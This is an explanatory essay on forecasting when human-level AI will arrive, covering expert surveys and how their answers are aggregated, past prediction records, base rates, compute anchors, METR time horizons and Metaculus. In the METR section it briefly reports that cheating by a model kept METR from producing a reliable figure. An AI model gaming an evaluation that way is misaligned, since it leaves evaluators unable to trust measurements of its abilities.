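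| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within 25 years | Chance within 38 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years | 58% | 73% |
| Ben | 4 years | 25 years | 83 years | 50% | 65% |
| Cleo | 30 years | 200 years | 660 years | 8% | 12% |
| Average of the three curves | | | | 39% | 50% |

The median of the three people's medians is Ben's 25 years. But the averaged curve has reached only 39% by then, because Cleo's forecast adds so little to it, and it doesn't reach 50% until year 38. The mean of the three medians is about 82 years. A newspaper could truthfully describe 25, 38 or 82 years as what the respondents expect on average.

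Cleo affects the far end of the curve even more. Ada and Ben are both at least 90% sure that HLMI will arrive within 83 years, but the averaged curve takes almost 350 years to reach 90%. Real surveys include people with much more extreme views than Cleo's. Some answer "never", which Grace and colleagues count as 100 million years. This does limited harm when they average probabilities, because such a person adds 0% in every year of interest. Averaging the years would not give a useful estimate, since the mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance was about 784,000 years.

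Adamczewski prefers to take the median probability for each year, which in the example is always Ben's. This stops extreme answers from stretching the result, but Cleo could also change her answer from 200 years to 2,000 without affecting it. He has "very low" confidence that his method is better.

LEAP's 2050 is the median expert's answer, whereas ESPAI's 2047 comes from an averaged curve. The dates also refer to different milestones, and the surveys were two and a half years apart. The closeness of the two dates is therefore not much evidence that either is right.

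### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive at most slightly later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet in the 2023 survey the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, so it is not a fluke of one survey. Differences between respondents don't explain it either, because the organizers randomly assigned who got which question.

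The questions also differ in that only the HLMI one tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering the FAOL question might therefore be allowing for wars and other disasters, but this can't explain much of the gap unless they are extremely pessimistic. By Adamczewski's calculation, the original method gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI has already passed 50%. To explain the whole gap, disruption would have to prevent or delay about three in five of the cases in which machines would otherwise have been ready.

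The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just thought about the job that seems hardest to automate may be much more cautious about predicting when all jobs will be automated. People answering the HLMI question weren't first asked to think about such jobs, although "every task" includes the hardest parts of every job.

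Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, such as lifting a patient, while "task" made them think of work done at a computer. They also suspected that some people estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them not to.

Nobody knows how much each of these explanations contributes. An experiment could help, for example by asking about surgeons and truck drivers before the HLMI question too. If the HLMI date then came out decades later, question order would be the main cause.

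The FAOL date may not be the only mistaken one, because the HLMI date also has a problem. The 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 24 years and the solution of a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in 27. Machines that do every task better than people should be at least as good at famous open problems, so the second date should not be later than the first. The difference is small, and different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that respondents were not thinking through everything that "every task" includes.

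A third way of asking supports an earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At the same speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. But each person judged only their own area, and HLMI would not arrive until the slowest area reached human level.

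Because of this gap, quoting either date alone is misleading. One journalist could write that experts expect machines to outperform people by 2047, and another that experts think some jobs are safe until the next century, and both would be quoting the same survey correctly. In practice people quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and none gave only FAOL.

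He solves this by treating the questions as two versions of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. His median method then gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends quoting 2048 and 2103 instead of 2073, along with the range of opinion, which was very wide. A quarter of the experts gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%.

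Pooling the two dates makes it harder to pick whichever one suits an argument. But if some people took the FAOL question to be about adoption, the pooled date mixes when machines will be able to do the work with when employers will use them for it. It is probably better to give both original dates and explain that they conflict.

The answers conflict much less at the early end of the curves, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare. The 50% dates are 69 years apart, but the 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, are ten years apart. Even on the question that produced the later dates, respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every job by 2037.

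## How much weight do expert forecasts deserve?

A 10% chance by 2037 is a reason to prepare only if the people who estimated it know something about the subject. Critics have several reasons to doubt that. Famous AI researchers have been badly wrong before, most people who receive a survey don't answer it, and many experts have money or a reputation at stake. Knowing how to build AI also may not help much in predicting it. The evidence gives good reason to distrust any exact date but much less reason to think human-level AI is remote, because recent forecasts of what AI can do have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

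### Early predictions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, when the most useful AI programs were hand-written sets of rules for narrow jobs. Minsky's was vaguer, but on any ordinary reading it had passed by 2000.

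Both men knew as much about AI as anyone alive and still predicted badly. But people remember these two predictions because they were so wrong. Michie's 1972 survey, in which only about a third of respondents chose 20 years, is a fairer sample of what researchers thought.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Their database appears to count Michie's whole survey as one prediction, which gives a lot of weight to people who volunteer a date in public.

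A forecast that always puts human-level AI 20 years away can be rational, even if it looks like wishful thinking. Someone who gives it a constant 3.4% chance of arriving in any year will always see an even chance of it arriving within 20 years. But they should lose confidence in the 3.4% as the years pass without it. If that figure had been right since 1965, the chance of still having no human-level AI in 2025 would have been only one in eight. In ESPAI, by contrast, respondents' expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

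Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, later traced this finding to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Her main clue, described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), was that the public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error. Their data therefore don't show whether experts predict better than non-experts.

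Other criticisms of the early forecasters still hold. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the predicted dates differ by about a century, so many of them must be wrong, even if they are informative as a group. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded from case studies that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgment.

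### Who answers the surveys

About 85% of the researchers ESPAI contacted in 2023 did not take part. If half of the respondents expected HLMI by some year, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the others thought. How well the respondents represent the whole group depends on whether people's opinions about AI affected their decision to answer.

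In AI Impacts' 2025 FAQ, Grace gave evidence on whether people worried about AI were more likely to respond to the survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could see only the first three pages. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so the questions about human extinction did not drive many away. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or not at all gave a median chance of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else.

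Grace found some imbalances in who responded. Women were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They make up only about a tenth of the field, so their lower response rate has a limited effect on the results. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the survey's forecast date earlier.

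Grace is defending her own survey, and most of her checks concern the answers about risk, so they are weaker evidence about the dates. Someone who considers all talk of human-level AI silly might delete an email about the future of AI progress without opening it. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that around 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it is, and all of those people expect HLMI later than the median respondent does, the true median would shift only slightly, to about the 55th percentile of respondents' answers, assuming the other non-respondents think like the respondents.

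Selection bias is a much more serious problem when people volunteer. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters for a 2025 survey, mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, much sooner than ESPAI's respondents did. Events between the two surveys might explain some of the gap, but people who follow AI news closely enough to enter a forecasting contest are not typical researchers.

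### What forecasters stand to gain

The leaders of the big AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most LEAP experts. They also need investors to pay for data centers, and investors are more likely to do so if they expect AGI within three years than within thirty. Skeptical academics have incentives too. If scaling is enough to reach AGI, research that doesn't need a giant computer cluster loses much of its value. Professors are also more likely to be remembered for predicting AGI too early, as Simon did, than for predicting it too late.

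The Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems each with a $1 million reward, are a rare test of both sides. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored him or dismissed what companies say.

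OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Hassabis had predicted the wrong company and a date about two months too early. The forecast from the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had no AI product to sell, was much further off.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, describes how he decided how seriously to take Hassabis in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Hassabis's remark influenced his forecast more than anything else. Mayland gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2030, about twice the panel's median.

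One successful forecast does not show that executives' forecasts are reliable in general. Hassabis was talking about a specific project inside his own company, where he could see results that outsiders could not, and he named a date soon enough for people to hold him to it. Nobody has comparable private information about when machines will be able to do every job, so an executive's forecast of AGI deserves less trust than the same person's forecast about next year's model.

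### Does building AI help in forecasting it?

AI engineers know which methods are currently working, but the arrival of AGI also depends on investment, chip supplies, politics and other people's future discoveries. Training neural networks gives no special insight into most of those. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports no systematic differences between the predictions of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists in LEAP's first three rounds, so any extra knowledge the builders have has not changed their predictions much.

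A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence on whether experts are more accurate than other forecasters. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who on average scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

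Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. These assumptions had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, anyone forecasting AI should look at the trend before consulting an expert.

On the AI questions, the experts did better than the superforecasters, though neither group did well. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

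| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% scores (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% scores about 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. Knowledge of AI helped a little, but the superforecasters' general habit of expecting slow change, which serves them well in geopolitics, hurt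 them here.

### Recent forecasts, scored

LEAP asked experts about the Millennium Prize problems in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI did so a year later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), but that question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

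LEAP's experts were slightly less wrong than this suggests. Their question depends on the Clay Institute reporting a solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a problem solved. Mayland gave the 2027 date only 2% for that reason. That version of the question will probably resolve as "no", even though AI has already done the mathematics. The waiting period may also have lowered the 2030 forecast, which was 20%, since several panelists mentioned it. It can't explain the 40% chance they gave that AI would not contribute to any accepted solution by 2040, because that date left plenty of time for checking.

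The date also depended on a decision that nobody could have predicted from trends. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI started its effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the problems. He estimates that the computation would have cost about $15 million at OpenAI's public prices for GPT-6 Astra.

LEAP's experts underestimated AI's progress in programming too. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that this meant five problems out of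 15. With so few problems, luck matters a great deal. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each problem would solve between two and eight of them about 95% of the time. Still, no earlier model had solved more than one.

The volunteers in the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast benchmark results more accurately. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
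|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
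| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The revenue forecast surprised Epoch AI most. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still far too low. The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone.

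### Forecasts that were too fast

The same forecasters expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. A better-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI automates programming and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system got 74.5%. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

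The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has a longer record. According to its *Predictions*, its 69 forecasts scored 57%, with half credit for partial hits. They scored 75% on what companies would build and how people would adopt it, but only 38% on investment and on geopolitics, often because predicted deals never closed.

Physical technology can also progress more slowly than forecasters expect. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters who have seen AI benchmarks improve faster than expected should be careful about expecting the same of robots, power stations and factories.

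### What a few results can show

An event given a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so a single such event doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. Several are stronger evidence, but less so if they share a cause. If the four AI results from the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 500 by the experts' probabilities and about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But the results were linked, because better language models improved all the scores at once. However closely linked they were, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest single probability, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Even these upper limits are low enough to suggest that both groups, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress.

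Faster benchmark progress than forecasters expected doesn't imply that AGI will come sooner than they think. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. In the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how well those scores measure AI's ability to do an ordinary job. Erdil, for example, expects full automation to take much longer than many people who make similar benchmark forecasts. The record is therefore evidence against long timelines that assume slow benchmark progress, but it has little bearing on those based on the gap between benchmark performance and the ability to do real work.

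### When 23% is not a probability

Even a good survey can mislead if the people who run it misdescribe an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a figure of 23% from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as the chance of "rapid" progress, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The figure was actually an expected share of the panel's votes for that scenario. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) compared the mistake to confusing a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the votes with a 55% chance that the candidate will win.

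Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She thinks 80% of the panel will recognize it if it happens, and 15% will choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. She should then expect 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%, of the panel to choose "rapid", which is more than twice the probability she gives rapid progress. Another expert with quite different beliefs could give the same answer, so nobody can infer the experts' beliefs from the 23%.

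The institute had corrected its report by December 2, 2025, but the mistake had already spread, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the 23% as a probability that month. The corrected figure isn't entirely reliable either, because at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended asking about votes, saying it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. But the institute could also have asked the experts directly how likely they thought rapid progress was.

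### How to combine 1%, 10% and 50%

When experts disagree, the overall forecast depends on how their answers are combined. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by some date at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 20%, while the median is 10%.

A third method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

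(1/99 × 1/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.104

Converting back to a probability gives 0.104/1.104, or about 9%. With this method, going from 1% to 10% is a big step because the odds grow 11-fold. With an ordinary average, it is a smaller step than going from 10% to 50%.

The ordinary average is right if one of the three experts has the correct understanding of AI and you have no idea which. The true probability is then equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 50%, which averages to about 20%. Part of the dispute about AGI fits this description. The chance of AGI in the next few years may be tiny if LeCun is right that language models lack something essential, but it may be large if Patel is right that AI will soon be able to find whatever is missing. Averaging their odds would mostly discard the possibility that Patel is right.

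The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts understand the problem in roughly the same way and their estimates differ because some overestimate the strength of the evidence and others underestimate it. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery made everyone multiply their odds by four, the experts' probabilities would become about 4%, 31% and 80%, and the geometric method would give 29% whether you combined the opinions before or after the discovery. The ordinary average would give 38% if you updated first and then averaged, but 51% if you averaged first and then updated.

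The weakness of geometric averaging is that one very confident skeptic can almost override everyone else. If the first expert says one in a million instead of 1%, the geometric result falls from 9% to about 0.5%, while the ordinary average barely moves and the median stays at 10%. People are bad at expressing such small chances. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. Geometric averaging is therefore risky to use on survey answers, because its result depends heavily on the difference between 1% and one in a million.

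Averaging expert forecasts can give the wrong answer if the experts have independent evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50% and each finds an independent clue that raises their estimate to 80%. Each clue multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%, whereas averaging gives 80%. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and use the same models, so agreement between a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent clues.

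In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But those were short-term questions, and the median ignores how extreme the other answers are. For a decision about AGI, where the disagreement is mainly over which view of AI is right, the ordinary average is usually the better choice, provided that the individual answers appear beside it. Someone considering a precaution that is worthwhile only above a 15% chance would take it based on the ordinary average but reject it based on either of the other two methods.

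## What do trends, models and markets say about timing?

Instead of polling researchers, forecasters can also estimate when human-level AI will arrive from how often long searches succeed, how much computing power such a machine might need, how quickly AI is improving, or what people with points or money at stake expect. Each method depends on its own assumptions, and the estimates range from "probably next year" to "probably not this century".

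### Base rates

Suppose you knew nothing about AI except that the field began in 1956 and had not produced human-level AI 70 years later. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

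1 / (*n* + 2)

After 70 failures, that is 1/72, or 1.4%. Each further failure lowers the chance slightly, so the probability of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/81. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

This gives about 12% for the next 10 years and 26% for the next 25.

With *n* = 0, the rule absurdly gives researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, or 99.7% if each trial lasts a day instead of a year. In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead based the first year's chance on comparable goals, such as the ambitions of other research fields and famous mathematical conjectures, and settled on about 1 in 300. Replacing the 2 in Laplace's formula with 300 lowers the chance for the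 next ten years to 10/379, or 2.6%.

Davidson also counted trials by research effort and computing power, which have grown much faster than the number of years. If effort doubles every decade, the next decade will contain about as much work as all previous decades combined. After weighing these versions, he put the probability of human-level AI at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These figures are only a starting point, because the method ignores how capable current systems are and everything else about AI except that nobody has succeeded yet. But even the lowest figure is a few percent per decade, so anyone who puts the chance far below that needs a specific reason.

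### Computing power and the brain

Ajeya Cotra, also then at Open Philanthropy, used much more information in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and calculated it in four steps:

1. **Estimate the computation needed with the methods of 2020.** If a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes a billion seconds (32 years) to mature, its development takes 10²⁴ operations. Evolution might have needed 10⁴¹, counting every nervous system that ever lived. Cotra's other anchors mostly fell between these two.
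2. **Reduce that requirement over time** as training methods improve.
3. **Project what a developer could afford** as chips get cheaper and budgets grow.
4. **Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the requirement** for each anchor, and weight the anchors by plausibility.

Her median was about 2050. Exponential growth makes the large gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ less important. At the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the gap would take 17 years to close.

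Some of Cotra's assumptions now look wrong. She expected better methods to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years would cut it 16-fold in a decade, while tripling efficiency every year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, would cut it about 59,000-fold. But they measured the computation needed to match abilities that models already had, which may fall faster than the computation needed to reach new ones. The largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and did not produce human-level AI, so that anchor was too low for the methods of the time. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

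Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, had a more basic objection. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Cotra's model has no good way to address this, other than its very wide range of requirements.

### How METR measures time horizons

Today's forecasters rely more on how quickly AI is improving, and the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

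chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *k* determines how sharply success falls on longer tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.84, and the model should succeed on about 64% of eight-hour tasks and 36% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster.

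METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That week is probably a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures normally are, so comparing it with Mythos Preview's 3 hours and 6 minutes would be misleading.

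At that pace, AI would progress from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, about a working year, in some 20 months, reaching them by mid-2028. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled only about every seven months, and at that rate AI would not reach 2,000-hour tasks until early 2030.

Nobody knows what length of task would amount to human-level AI. Cotra, who now works at METR, suggests in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the question may stop making sense for tasks longer than a few weeks. A person can't usefully split an hour of debugging among several colleagues, but companies routinely split year-long projects into shorter jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because planning the division requires understanding the whole project.

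Cotra's changing forecast shows how fast the trend has moved. In January 2026 she predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, her guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

### What the trend leaves out

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human times are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured them for only 5 of the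 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. Another problem is cheating, which kept METR from producing a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Equal percentage increases in task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

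The biggest weakness is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular workplace, and produce results that a program can check. METR notes that agents do worse on messier work and score substantially lower when people judge the overall quality. Its November update included some work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful.

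Data from inside AI companies suggest this matters a great deal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own employees' use of AI. A projection for September 2026 put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were smaller but still 33-fold and 41-fold.

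The companies' figures could be too low, because employees may give AI impossible tasks, or harder tasks as the models improve. The figures also don't cover Anthropic, which may be ahead. But the bias would have to be enormous to explain a 33-fold gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes another test of ordinary work, in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

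### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster has to choose a threshold and a growth rate. The AI Futures Project's early models did this with METR's horizons by estimating the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers and when the trend would reach it.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the models behind *AI 2027*. One version assumed that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. This happens whether AI starts with tasks of an hour or a second, so the measurements meant to anchor the forecast hardly affected it. titotal also argued that the curve fit past data badly and had too little justification.

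Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that can do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. And if AI can eventually do tasks of any length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen through steady doubling.

Lifland's argument makes acceleration plausible at some stage, but it doesn't show when acceleration starts or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. METR's data up to March 2025 fit steady doubling much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. So titotal was right that the model's precise dates had little support.

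The project's dates have since moved in both directions.

| Date | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates programming and reaches superintelligence in 2027 | – |
| Around the start of 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is late 2029 | Later |
| April 2026 | The same median is mid-2028 | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 | Slightly earlier |
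| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Much earlier |

The milestones in the table differ. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher has to replace the research staff too. The first date in the table was also never a median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

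By August 2026 the forecasters preferred to extrapolate "uplift", or how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, and thought that the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months. He put the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the coder would arrive in spring 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, at the high end of what one METR experiment found, the coder would arrive a year later. METR thought that experiment understated the gain, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

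The November revision came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance.

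When they then kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts, by contrast, gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

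The forecasters were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but their new dates are fragile. When a result was very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, and keeping only the simulations that match the result doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason for the change. Outsiders can't easily check the acceleration because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

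### The Metaculus forecast

On Metaculus, anyone can forecast and earn points for accuracy. Its best-known question about AGI is Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*. To count, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions
- score highly on exam questions in many fields
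- solve most of a set of interview-level programming problems

As recently as 2020, the forecasters' median answer was 50 years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year. Longterm Wiki's March 15 copy of the forecast shows a median of September 2032, from about 1,800 forecasters. AI's recent successes in mathematics came after that and may have changed the forecast.

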